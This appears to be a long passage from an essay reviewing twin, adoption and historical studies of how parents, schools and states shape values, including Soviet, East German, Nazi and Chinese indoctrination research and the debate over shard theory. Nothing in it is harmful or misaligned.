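The German study measured only the values parents hold, not the values they want their children to adopt, and Kandler and colleagues cite research showing that parents distinguish the two. If an ambitious father sets out to raise a modest son and succeeds, the difference between them counts in the study as a sign that parents have little influence.

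The non-shared part is the largest, at 65%, but some of it is measurement error. After the researchers corrected for inconsistent answers, it fell to about 50%, while the genetic share rose to 37%. The remaining non-shared part could include different friends and experiences. It could also include parenting, since two children may interpret the same lesson differently, much as Sperber's theory of transmission would predict.

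Younger children give similar results, with one exception. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. Each child sorted 20 cartoon stickers by how important they were. The stickers showed a character doing things such as helping others. Genes accounted for 29% of the differences in self-transcendence, 31% in conservation and 47% in self-enhancement, with no detectable effect of shared environment on any of the three. The exception was openness to change, where shared environment accounted for 19% of the differences and genes for none.

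Children from religious families gave more weight to conservation than children from secular ones. Seven-year-olds don't choose their religion, and twins grow up with the same one, so an effect of religious upbringing should have appeared as shared environment, but it did not. Either the likeness was partly genetic, since religious parents may pass on a conservative temperament, or a sample with only 62 identical pairs was too small to detect a real effect of upbringing. The second possibility is a reason for caution about the estimates of zero shared environment in this literature.

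### Which church, and how devout

Parents are much better at passing on group membership. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, excerpted in a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis, 82% of Protestant parents, 81% of Catholic parents and 86% of parents with no religion had teenagers who identified the same way. Children don't inherit a denomination genetically, so they have to learn from somebody which church their family belongs to.

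Upbringing strongly affects which religion or party people name, but it has less effect on how devout or how conservative they are. Eaves and colleagues drew this contrast for religion in 1990, and Hatemi and McDermott drew it for politics in 2012.

Denmark, where few people are religious, offers a similar contrast between public and private religion. *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society* reports on a web survey of 2,237 same-sex twins born between 1970 and 1989. On most questions, fraternal twins were nearly as alike as identical twins, which indicates that the shared environment had a large influence. But genes had more influence on whether people prayed, believed in God and found comfort in religion than on whether they went to church. Going to church is visible to others, and a family can insist on it. In Kelman's terms, parents can secure compliance with outward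 practice more easily than they can instill belief.

The contrast is a matter of degree. Bradshaw and Ellison used American twins to study four aspects of religious life: taking part in organized religion, personal religiosity and spirituality, conservative religious ideology, and transformations and commitments. Genes explained 19% to 65% of the differences, depending on the aspect, and shared and unshared environments explained the rest.

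Genes also help explain why devout people tend to hold particular political views. Using twins from the United States and Australia, Ksiazkiewicz (2019) found that genes explained more of the link between religiosity and political attitudes than social influences did. Religiosity also accounted for more of the genetic influence on political attitudes than personality did.

Parents who want to instill values have succeeded only weakly if their child just stays in the family's church or party. A person can keep the family's religion for life and rarely act on it. But membership can still affect values later, because it influences whom people meet and whose approval they want.

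### After children leave home

If young people were only complying with their parents, then once they leave home and can choose for themselves, twins should become less alike and the shared environment should matter less.

In a study of 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of adult male twins, aged 33 on average, the men rated how religious they were now and how religious they had been when growing up, according to the study's abstract in Discover's *Heritability of religiosity*. Identical twins correlated at 0.69 and fraternal twins at 0.59 for adolescence, compared with 0.62 and 0.42 for the present. The share of the differences due to shared environment fell from 56% in adolescence to 18% in adulthood, while the genetic share rose from 12% to 44%.

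Those men were recalling their adolescence many years later. Each may have judged his youthful faith by how often the family went to church, which his twin would also remember. That would make brothers in both identical and fraternal pairs seem similarly religious in adolescence, and would exaggerate the later decline.

A study that followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood found a smaller change. Uzefovsky and colleagues report that the heritability of religious values rose from 29% to 41% over that period, while the share of differences due to the twins' shared environment fell from 44% to 37%. A religious home therefore still influences young people after they move out, though its influence may weaken further by their thirties.

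Hatemi and colleagues reported in 2009 that the shared environment influences political attitudes while young people live with their parents, and that this influence fades once they leave. It is less clear whether the same trend holds for values in general. If a home's influence were strongest in childhood and then declined, it should be easy to detect in seven-year-olds, yet the Israeli study detected it for only one of four groups of values. The German children, aged 7 to 11, were barely more influenced by their shared environment than the Australian adults. Religion and politics may be different because families talk about them openly and act on them together, by going to services or voting for the same party, whereas few families have a regular shared practice for a value like stimulation.

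Environments still matter as the influence of genes grows. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that a naturally curious child gets more room to act on that curiosity with age, and that parents, teachers and friends then encourage it. Twin studies count the result as genetic, although this encouragement is part of the cause.

### Adopted children

Adoption studies test parents' influence more directly than twin studies do, and they don't depend on assumptions about identical twins. Adoptive parents and their children share a home but no recent ancestry, so any similarity in their values must come from the environment, unless agencies deliberately placed children with families resembling their birth parents.

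*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby et al., 2021) provides the best evidence on lasting parental influence. It measured seven political attitudes in 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of these attitudes, both parents had influenced their children through genes and through the environment. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the effects of the home environment were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

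The results fit parts of the twin evidence well. How religious people are, as distinct from which religion they belong to, was again among the more heritable traits. Parents had more influence on where people place themselves politically, which is closer to a group label.

But twin studies had led many researchers to expect parents to have no lasting influence. In passages excerpted on Hypothesis, Willoughby and colleagues write that twin studies from the 1970s and 1980s attributed twins' similar views on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty almost entirely to genes. They also describe a 2002 study of adopted and biological children aged 12 to 15, by Abrahamson and colleagues, which found that the shared environment had significant effects on both conservatism and religiousness. Those effects might have lasted only while the children lived at home, but the findings from families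 with grown children make this less likely for at least some attitudes.

Twin studies could have missed such an influence if identical twins' surroundings are unusually similar or if gene combinations matter, since either would make the studies underestimate the effect of the shared environment. *We still do not understand family resemblance*, another post on The Infinitesimal, describes a wider mismatch between family data and standard genetic models. Identical twins are often more alike than the models predict, and adoptive relatives clearly resemble each other even though the models predict no resemblance. The post does not settle which assumption is wrong.

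Political orientation could persist as little more than a family label. That explanation is less plausible for egalitarianism, which resembles Schwartz's universalism and can guide choices well outside politics. Its transmission in adoptive families suggests that parents can sometimes instill a value that lasts more than a decade into adulthood. But the evidence only shows what people endorse in a questionnaire, and many people over 30 still see their parents and care what they think.

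## What heritability can and cannot show

Twin studies find that genes account for a fair share of the differences in values between people within one population, and that the homes they grew up in usually account for less. The studies don't explain why the population as a whole values what it does, and a government or religious movement usually wants to change that average. They therefore don't show that schools and governments have little power over what people value.

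### Two countries with the same heritability

Suppose researchers measure concern for strangers on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 40 in Country A and 60 in Country B. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 10 points in both countries, so the averages are two standard deviations apart. About 98% of people in A score below B's average.

Suppose also that the two populations are genetically alike and the gap is entirely due to culture, because B's schools, stories and laws all encourage people to help strangers. Within each country, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 100. Genetic differences account for 40 of this and individual experiences for the other 60, so heritability is 40% in both countries. Yet genes contribute nothing to the gap between them. Babies from A who grew up in B would score 20 points higher, on average,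 than if they had grown up in A.

A twin study in either country would not detect the effect of culture. Everyone in the sample shares the same culture, so it does not make twins any more alike than strangers. If a researcher pools equal numbers of twins from both countries, the gap between the countries adds another 100 to the variance and shows up as shared environment.

| | Country A | Country B | Both together |
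|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Identical twins' correlation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Fraternal twins' correlation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Genes | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Shared environment | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Non-shared environment | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Nobody's genes or upbringing differ between the columns. Only the choice of whom to study does.

The example doesn't show that real gaps between countries are cultural. A heritability of 40% in each country would be just as compatible with a genetic gap. To find the cause, researchers need other evidence, such as what happens to migrants or to people on either side of a new border.

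### Languages, arms and red hair

People learn their native language entirely from others. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, asks in *Heritability* what would happen if everyone in the world had the same DNA. Eye color would vary much less and height somewhat less, but people would speak as many native languages as they do now, so the heritability of native language is zero.

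In a city where half the families speak French and half speak Dutch, every pair of twins, identical or fraternal, would share a native language. The twin formulas would therefore attribute 0% of the variation in native language to genes and 100% to shared environment. In a town where everybody speaks French, there would be no variation to explain, even though the children would have learned the language from others just as thoroughly.

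The number of arms a person has is also a trait with a heritability near zero, even though genes direct the growth of arms. Nearly everyone is born with two, and most people who have fewer probably lost one in an accident. So a trait with low heritability may be completely learned or may hardly depend on learning.

A high heritability doesn't show that society can't change a trait, either. Byrnes quotes an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that despises red-haired children. Their mothers fail to feed them, other children bully them and schools discriminate against them. Genes for red hair would then correlate with low IQ scores, but the society could remove the link by treating the children decently. A twin study would count the effects of the mistreatment as genetic, just as it counts the effects of adults encouraging a naturally curious child.

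Genes could also affect how readily children accept what their families teach. Byrnes imagines that conformist children tend to go to college if they grow up in one kind of home but not in another. Identical twins would be equally conformist and share a home, so they would make similar choices more often than fraternal twins. The twin method would treat this as a genetic effect, although the direction of the effect depends on the home. Byrnes cites a 2020 adoption study that looked for this kind of interaction in how long people stayed in education and found that the effects of genes and homes simply added up. That is some evidence against the problem in education, but conformity might matter more for religion or politics, where families differ about what is right.

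### When everyone gets the same lessons

Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait that genetic differences account for, so it can change while the effects of genes stay the same. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argue in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* that researchers should expect it to change as cultures do. If people's surroundings become more uniform, for example, genetic differences account for a larger share of the remaining variation.

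In Country A, genes contributed 40 units of variance and the environment 60. Suppose the state replaces a patchwork of local schools with a single curriculum, and the environmental part falls to 20. Heritability rises from 40% to 67% (40 out of a new total of 60). If the curriculum also raised everyone's concern for strangers by 20 points, a twin study would not detect the increase. A state could therefore teach a value to a whole nation, and twin researchers would later find that the value was highly heritable and that families had little influence on it.

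Uchiyama and colleagues' main example is skin cancer. Pale skin burns more easily, so genes for skin color affect the risk. The heritability of skin cancer should be highest in a sunny country where people have many different skin colors but similar habits. As sunscreen, hats and shade become common, pale people lose much of their extra risk and heritability should fall. The researchers describe this as culture "masking" a genetic effect. Tanning salons could unmask it, because they endanger pale customers more than dark-skinned ones. Because people generally try to avoid skin cancer, Uchiyama and colleagues expect heritability to fall overall, but they knew of no study that had tested this.

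Their example also shows that uniformity can raise or lower heritability. If everyone uses sunscreen, habits are uniform, but genes make less difference to people's risk. The single curriculum could have the same effect. If it helped naturally unsympathetic children most, it might cut the genetic part of the variance from 40 to 10. Heritability would then be 10 out of 30, or 33%, lower than before the reform.

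Nearly thirty commentaries appeared with the article, and some were hostile. One was titled "Measuring heritability: Why bother?" and another called changes in heritability "unpredictable and of limited use". The complaint about prediction is fair for values. Researchers can predict that sunscreen will protect pale people most, but they can't predict which lessons in kindness will do most for children who are unkind by temperament. Without that knowledge, they can explain a rise or a fall in heritability equally well after it happens.

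Others accepted the general approach. *The evolutionary dance between culture, genes, and everything in between* (2022) agreed that measuring culture better could help uncover genetic effects on behavior. Waring, Wood and Xue (2021), in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, expected masking to be the stronger effect and suggested that people increasingly adapt to their surroundings through culture instead of genetic change. Most behavioral geneticists already accept that a heritability estimate applies to one population at one time, and none of this changes that.

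Estimates also depend on whether researchers account for parents passing on habits as well as genes. *Missing compared to what?* (Feldman and Ramachandran, 2018) shows that adding cultural inheritance to the standard models can sharply reduce the estimated genetic contribution. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* reports that this lowers estimates for IQ from 50–80% to 29–42%. The correction may be smaller for values, since the German twins resembled their parents no more than genes alone would predict.

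### Upbringings that are rare in twin studies

Byrnes thinks that most ordinary parenting choices have little or no lasting effect on a child's adult personality, and that twin and adoption studies are good evidence for this. But the evidence covers only fairly common ways of raising children, mostly in middle-class homes in rich countries. Conditions outside that range can have lasting effects. Severe malnutrition in childhood obviously does, and children adopted from a very poor country into a rich one have higher IQs as adults. The studies also offer no direct evidence about new technologies or new styles of parenting, since none of the people in them grew up with these.

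Skilled parenting may also be too rare for its effects to show up in twin and adoption studies. Byrnes mentions David Burns, a pioneer of cognitive behavioral therapy, who claims that a single two-hour session with him can usually cure depression that has resisted other treatment. Byrnes believes him and finds it plausible that a child adopted by Burns would learn to handle emotions unusually well and be less prone to depression as an adult. These studies provide almost no evidence for or against this, because hardly any parents have Burns's skills.

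Even a large effect of upbringing can go unnoticed. Suppose a method of upbringing raises a value by two standard deviations, as much as the gap between Countries A and B. If the variance without the method is 1 and a proportion *p* of families use it, it adds 4*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance.

| Families using the method | Share of all differences it explains |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% |
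| 1 in 100 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 26% |
| Half | 50% |
| All | 0% |

A study of a few hundred twin pairs could not reliably detect an effect of 3.8%, let alone 0.4%. Many of the most ambitious attempts to instill values fall near the top or bottom of this table, because communes and religious sects raise very few children and a national school system reaches almost all of them. Twin studies are therefore a poor way to judge whether these attempts succeed, though this is no reason to think that they do.

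Byrnes also suggests that a family's influence lasts longer when it introduces a child to something the child might not otherwise discover. About one American in 100,000 lives in Churubusco, Indiana, but someone who grew up there is far more likely to live there as an adult. Other people might like it just as much but will never think of moving there. But everyone discovers dishonesty and vanity without help, and by adulthood people have had about 200,000 hours to try such behavior and find out whether it suits them.

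If Byrnes is right, parents should find it easier to pass on an obscure creed than to make a child more honest. This is informed speculation, but it fits the evidence that parents influence which church their children belong to more than how devout the children are. It also suggests why the common values in Schwartz's scheme might be hard to shift, since every child comes across kindness and ambition somewhere.

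### The dispute over shard theory

In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how people acquire values, which they hoped would help with training AI. According to the theory, genes provide crude reward circuitry, and people learn their values from the rewards it produces. Thoughts and actions that lead to reward become more likely in similar situations. Over time, this produces many separate tendencies, or "shards", each of which influences decisions in particular circumstances.

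Byrnes, whose ideas about the brain had influenced the theory, gave the example of someone who loves the Charles River. There is no gene for loving it, but the person might have an inborn sense of beauty that the river appeals to, and might love it a little more after a first kiss on its banks.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that shard theory was close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He pointed out that moral, political and religious values are all moderately heritable, and argued that families influence them much less than people suppose. He also thought the theory wrongly predicted that heritability would fall with age. If genes did little more than set up a reward system before birth, experience should matter more as people grow up. But the heritability of many traits rises with age, and for intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy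 to about 80% in adulthood.

Pope was surprised to be taken for a believer in the blank slate. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values and does not predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

This reply is sound. People can differ in their inborn rewards and in how fast or persistently they learn, so the values they learn will differ partly for genetic reasons. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is unlikely to have built in any mathematics. Miller himself had worked on a 2012 study of the heritability of talking and texting on smartphones, which are too recent for anyone to have evolved genes for using them. He also wrote that behavioral genetics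 explains variation between people, not how traits develop. That makes it hard to use against a theory of development. But if shard theory is compatible with almost any heritability, twin studies can't support it either.

Byrnes argued that heritability rises with age because people need time to find the ways of living that suit their inborn rewards. He imagined a woman, Alice, whose inborn rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas. As a sheltered child she never hears any, so she shows no sign of this. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, and the ideas appeal to her when she comes across them. Byrnes added that the rewards also change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

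That shows that rising heritability doesn't refute shard theory, but it is not yet evidence for Byrnes's explanation. He admitted that he didn't know what kind of inborn reward would make anyone receptive to authoritarianism. His account could be tested, since it implies that heritability should rise more slowly in closed communities, where people come across fewer alternatives. Heritability also doesn't rise with age as generally as Miller's argument requires. A meta-analysis that Miller cited found that the heritability of personality falls slightly with age.

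Miller's argument was weaker on culture. He defined the shared environment to include all the experiences children share by growing up in the same household and culture. A commenter answered that these studies nearly always take place within one culture, so they can't detect how culture affects the average. The example of Countries A and B shows that the commenter was right. Even within a single culture, Miller probably understated the influence of families, since the largest review of twin studies found that the shared environment had a sizeable effect on social values.

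Some of Miller's critics went too far in the other direction. One quoted a claim that most traits would still be heritable in a genetically identical population, because families pass on culture. Miller correctly replied that this is false by definition, since heritability is zero without genetic differences. He was also right that moderate heritability is informative, because it shows that differences in values within the populations studied do not come purely from people's surroundings.

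Heritability could not show how much of a value is inborn. Pope and Turner had argued that genes can't directly wire in a fear of death as an abstract idea, because people learn the idea and each person stores it in different neurons. Miller answered that by this logic genes could not build a spine either, and that natural selection keeps whatever works. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since Pope and Turner were asking how a fear develops within one lifetime, not whether evolution could favor it. Some responses, such as the blink reflex, are present at birth, but people have to learn to want dollar bills. Evolution may have made people avoid death by giving them simpler reactions, such as a fear of heights and disgust at rotting flesh, from which they later learn a more general fear.

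The inborn part of what people want could be simple or quite elaborate, and the number of human genes doesn't settle which. Byrnes noted that humans have about 25,000 genes, too few to specify each of the roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells. Miller agreed, but said that genes can rely on regular features of the world to complete a complicated design, much as lungs need air to grow properly. Byrnes objected to the word "crude" in Pope and Turner's account, and guessed that describing the human reward system would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

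## Surveys of people schooled by communist and Nazi states

Twin studies cannot show what a national school system did to everyone's values, so researchers need to compare the people it taught with similar people it did not reach. Border changes, revolutions and textbook reforms have sometimes created such groups by accident. If the regime has since fallen, surveys can also show which of its lessons people kept once nobody was enforcing them.

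### The plan for a New Soviet Man

Yudkowsky and other writers on AI cite the Soviet Union's failed attempt to remake its citizens. *The Concept of the "New Soviet Man" and Its Short History* (Soboleva, 2017) traces how the plan developed. Early Bolshevik thinkers saw little need for moral lessons. Leon Trotsky and Alexander Bogdanov, who disagreed about much else, both expected people's morals to change once society did. By 1928, after a debate in the youth newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, the new person was fairly clearly defined as a committed Marxist and collectivist who was educated, healthy, active in public life, and ready to sacrifice themselves for society and future generations.

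From the 1930s, the state taught these qualities mainly by example. Children joined the Young Pioneers and later the Komsomol, the party's youth league. Schools, novels and films gave them heroes to imitate, such as Alexei Stakhanov, a miner famous for exceeding his quota. Painters and writers had to work in the official style, socialist realism, which showed ordinary life as it was supposed to be under socialism.

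In 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that a new community, the Soviet people, had come into being. That year's party program contained a "moral code of the builder of communism" and predicted that religion, corruption and drunkenness would disappear. According to Alfred B. Evans Jr.'s encyclopedia entry *Soviet Man*, people instead relied more and more on connections, favors and bribes over the following decades, although some worked hard to help others.

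Critics called the result *homo sovieticus*, a person who was passive, dependent on the authorities, careless with common property and afraid of responsibility. This was almost the opposite of the New Soviet Man, but people who believed in either type thought the system had deeply changed its citizens.

### Soviet and American answers around 1990

Independent researchers could test that belief only when the Soviet Union was close to collapse. In May 1990, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov asked random samples of people in Moscow and New York the same questions by telephone (*Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets*, 1991). The Muscovites were somewhat less favourable towards business and less willing to accept money as a solution to personal problems. But even after seventy years of Soviet teaching against capitalism, the two groups had basically similar attitudes to fairness and income inequality.

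The same researchers then ran a larger study, *Hunting for Homo Sovieticus* (Shiller, Boycko and Korobov, 1992), which drew on 2,670 interviews in Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Japan and the two parts of Germany. They wanted to separate attitudes from situations. A worker who never suggests improvements may lack initiative, or may have learned that the boss ignores suggestions. So they asked some questions about people's actual circumstances and others about imaginary situations, which they described identically to everyone.

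| Question | Ukraine | Russia (Omsk) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situations* | | | |
| It is worth trying to persuade your bosses to adopt a good idea | 53% | 60% | 90% |
| A petition from you and twenty neighbors would get dirty streets cleaned | 27% | 19% | 58% |
| A salesman who tries very hard to please must be foolish or strange | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| *Attitudes* | | | |
| Would risk a one-in-four chance of death for an operation to cure lifelong tiredness | 61% | 58% | 59% |
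| Would prefer fortune without fame to fame without fortune | 67% | 81% | 54% (New York) |

The large gaps were in the questions about situations. Answers to the question about the operation did not really differ, and people in Ukraine and Moscow answered the one about fame and fortune almost exactly like people in Tokyo. Only Omsk residents stood out, as the keenest on money.

The attempted coup of August 1991 interrupted the researchers' interviews in the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and they returned about four months later with a new sample. The share who thought it worth persuading their bosses was 53% in the first sample and 63% in the second. Deep attitudes should not change that fast, but each sample had only about 100 people, so the rise may be due to chance.

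The study's samples were small, so a real difference of ten points on one question could easily go unnoticed. No one surveyed Russians before 1917, so they may have differed more from Americans then than they did by the time of the study. The questions also fit *homo sovieticus* better than the New Soviet Man, since a selfless person might want neither fame nor fortune. The study is good evidence that Soviet citizens did not have a fundamentally different psychology, but weaker evidence about whether decades of lessons had made them more generous.

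### Religion under state atheism

The sociologist Paul Froese describes the Soviet state's campaign against religion in *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* (2004). The authorities destroyed churches, killed or imprisoned clergy, taught "scientific atheism" and created secular ceremonies to replace religious ones. Many people still believed in God when the campaign ended, including people far too young to remember life before the revolution.

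Froese argues that the officials misunderstood what keeps religion going. They could stop public worship, but atheist lectures and ceremonies did not give people what they had looked for in a faith. In Kelman's terms, many people complied with the state's atheism but few internalized it.

The revival of religion after 1991 is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then there was pressure to be religious. Orthodoxy had become a mark of being Russian, and some of those who returned to it were probably conforming again. East Germany, a more serious exception, remains one of the least religious places in the world more than three decades after its communist government fell. Protestant churches there had been losing influence before the communists arrived, so the new rulers were promoting a change that was already under way. Unbelief can evidently outlast the state that promoted it, though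 the Soviet record suggests that a state cannot count on this.

### East and West Germans after reunification

East and West Germany make a much better comparison than Moscow and New York, because they were one country until 1945. Incomes in the two parts were almost identical before the war, and the border between them resulted from bargaining among the Allies and the positions of their armies, not from any choice by Germans.

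*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) uses about 18,000 household survey responses from 1997 and 2002 on who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, seven years after reunification, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to say that this was only or mostly the state's job.

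The gap was larger among people who had spent longer under communism. Depending on the question, it was 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier. The oldest group were at least 15 when the war ended and had finished most or all of their schooling before the communists took power. Their views must have come largely from adult life under the system or from propaganda aimed at adults, so classroom lessons cannot be the whole explanation.

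East Germans could also have favored the state because they were poorer and gained more from it. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln controlled for household income, which made little difference, and then for public money flowing into each region, which accounted for about a quarter of the gap. Migration is harder to rule out. Around three million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they may have been those who most disliked state control. The researchers reply that if migration alone had caused the gap, the views of individual East Germans should have stayed the same, but they moved towards Western views between 1997 and 2002. Migration is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could still explain part of it.

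Over those five years the gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two-thirds of this came from people changing their minds and one-third from younger people replacing older ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln projected that, at the same pace, the gap would almost vanish within 20 to 40 years of reunification.

It has turned out to be more stubborn. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added answers from 2017.

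| | Smallest of the five questions | Largest of the five questions |
|---|---|---|
| East–West gap in 1997 | 14.8 points | 17.8 points |
| Total narrowing by 2002 | 3.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Total narrowing by 2017 | 4.4 points | 11.5 points |

In the fifteen years after 2002, the gap narrowed significantly only on help for the unemployed. At the pace of those years, views on care for the sick would take another 98 years to converge, a projection useful only as a sign that convergence had nearly stopped. The 2,327 people who answered in all three years showed no significant convergence after 2002, so most of the later narrowing came from older people dying and younger ones taking their place. West Germans had also become more favorable to the state.

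In 2018, East Germans in the survey answered questions about their lives under communism. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln used the answers to identify a group of opponents, who had joined the demonstrations or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. Even these opponents had favored state provision more than West Germans did in 1997, and the difference was clear on four of the five questions. Apparently, people could reject the communist government and still share its idea of what governments are for.

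The other result concerns people born between 1990 and 1999, who never lived under communism. Those with at least one parent from the East favored the state more on two of the five questions, whereas being born in the East made no detectable difference. The sample had fewer than 900 people, and parents pass on genes as well as opinions, as twin studies show. But genes are a poor explanation for a gap that opened after 1945, unless migration had sorted people by temperament.

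None of the three theories of cultural transmission fits all of this. If living conditions alone produced people's views, the gap should have closed soon after East and West came under the same laws, though conditions in the East remained worse. If views were drifting steadily back towards some natural resting point, they would have kept doing so after 2002. Copying from parents best explains why the gap persisted, but not why adults' views changed quickly in the late 1990s.

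Factors other than communist rule can produce such a gap. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* used the same survey questions and found that, on most of them, Turkish immigrants in western Germany also favored state provision more than West Germans did. Nobody asked East Germans these questions until 1997, after many had lost their jobs in the rapid privatization that followed reunification. Controlling for regional unemployment reduces the 1997 gap but leaves a good part of it.

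Support for state provision is also different from trust in the state. East Germans now trust state institutions less than West Germans do and are less satisfied with how democracy works, according to *How to explain the German East–West divide in support of a populist radical right party (AfD)* (2026). Researchers usually attribute this to East Germans feeling unfairly treated since reunification, so they probably didn't learn it in communist schools.

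The German pattern also appears in other countries. In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), the political scientists Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker compared surveys from post-communist countries with surveys from the rest of the world. People in post-communist countries were less supportive of democracy and markets and more supportive of state welfare, and the differences were larger among people who had lived under communism for longer. Communist governments had also preached the equality of men and women, but the researchers did not find greater support for it in post-communist countries. These comparisons are less secure than the German one because countries differ in many ways besides their past governments, but together they make it unlikely that the East German result is peculiar to Germany.

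### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

The Nazis held power for only twelve years, but they concentrated on a few messages. Teachers brought racial ideology into every subject, and 45 of the 105 pages in the official handbook for schooling the Hitler Youth covered it.

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for traces of Nazi indoctrination in surveys from 1996 and 2006, which covered about 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed antisemites only if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of the whole sample met this standard, compared with about 10% of people born in the 1930s. After controlling for education and other characteristics, they found that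 people born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else. The rate among everyone else was 3.6%.

The effect depended heavily on where people lived. Voigtländer and Voth looked up how each district had voted between 1890 and 1912, when several parties campaigned mainly against Jews. In a district where those parties had won no votes, being born in the 1930s raised the chance of committed antisemitism by about 4 percentage points. Every additional 10% of the vote for those parties added roughly 4 points more. Boyd and Richerson's model of conformist learners would predict something similar, since a lesson should take hold more easily when parents and neighbors already agree with it.

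Local differences in radio ownership, cinema seats and Nazi party membership did not predict where the effect was strongest. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organizations probably mattered more than broadcasts and films. That inference is indirect. Schools taught the same message everywhere, so the study had no group of German children who escaped it.

For the same reason, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of schooling from those of everything else that happened to this generation. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation. Those born in 1939 were only six when the regime fell and had barely started school. But hard childhoods alone would not obviously make people hostile to Jews, or make them more hostile in towns that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

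Men born in the 1920s had more years of Nazi schooling, but they were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical of these men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. They also show that fewer men of that age survived in places with more antisemitic activity, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

A prejudice against one group is narrower than a value in Schwartz's sense, but this one lasted through fifty years in which German schools and law opposed it. Few deliberate programs have had a clearer effect on people's conduct or opinions after release. The effect was still limited, since around nine in ten of the people the Nazis had taught as children did not hold these extreme views when surveyed.

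### China's new textbooks and old families

A reform in China came much closer to isolating the effect of lessons. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new high school politics textbooks, province by province, with the stated aim of shaping students' views. In each province, students who entered high school the year before the change used the old books for all three years, while those who entered a year later used the new ones. Teaching methods stayed much the same.

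In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared the differences between neighboring year groups in provinces that had switched curriculums with the differences between the same year groups in provinces that had not. This removes the effects of fixed differences between provinces and of changes that affected a whole year group across China.

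The new books shifted views of government, democracy and markets in the intended direction by around 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. A typical student taught from the new books would hold the intended views more strongly than 54% to 58% of students taught from the old ones. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China more democratic and were more doubtful about free markets. The shift was about as large among those who had left school a few years earlier as among recent leavers.

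Other lessons had no detectable effect. Students' sense of Chinese identity became slightly more inclusive, as the government wanted, and they cared slightly less about the environment, which it did not want, but both changes could have been chance. Behavior changed less than opinion did. Students who had used the new books made fewer risky investments, but they were not significantly more active in politics or more likely to have cooperated with ethnic minorities.

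Cantoni and colleagues considered whether students had only learned what to say. But the survey was private, answers covered the whole scale, and trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise along with trust in officials. The new university entrance exam might also have favored students who already agreed with the party, but the results on government and democracy were much the same among science students, for whom the politics exam counted for little. These checks make the finding fairly convincing for one elite university. They cannot show how the students would answer under a different government, since the one that wrote the textbooks is still in power.

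The Chinese state was much less successful at erasing what families taught. After 1949 it took land from landlords and rich peasants, and during the Cultural Revolution it shut their children out of education. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) traces the effects using archives, census records and household surveys. The revolutions made the next generation more equal, but the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16% more than other people and have over 11% more years of schooling. They are also more likely to see hard work as the way to succeed and are less troubled by inequality.

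The grandparents probably passed on some of these attitudes at home, despite official hostility. But the grandchildren might value effort because it has paid off for them, and the researchers found that kinship networks had also survived the revolutions. They could not rule out inherited ability or temperament either. So the study is stronger evidence that status persisted in these families than that values did.

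### How far adults' attitudes move

Data from stable countries suggest that a state that fails to shape children would find it difficult to persuade them later. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) analyzed 183 questions on attitudes and behavior that the General Social Survey asked the same Americans three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

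Three interviews can distinguish lasting change from random variation. Suppose a woman supports a policy in the first interview and opposes it in the second. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should usually match her second. If she has a settled view and her answers vary randomly around it, the first answer should predict the third about as well as the second does. For most questions, the answers looked more like random variation. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and for public behavior and prominent political issues.

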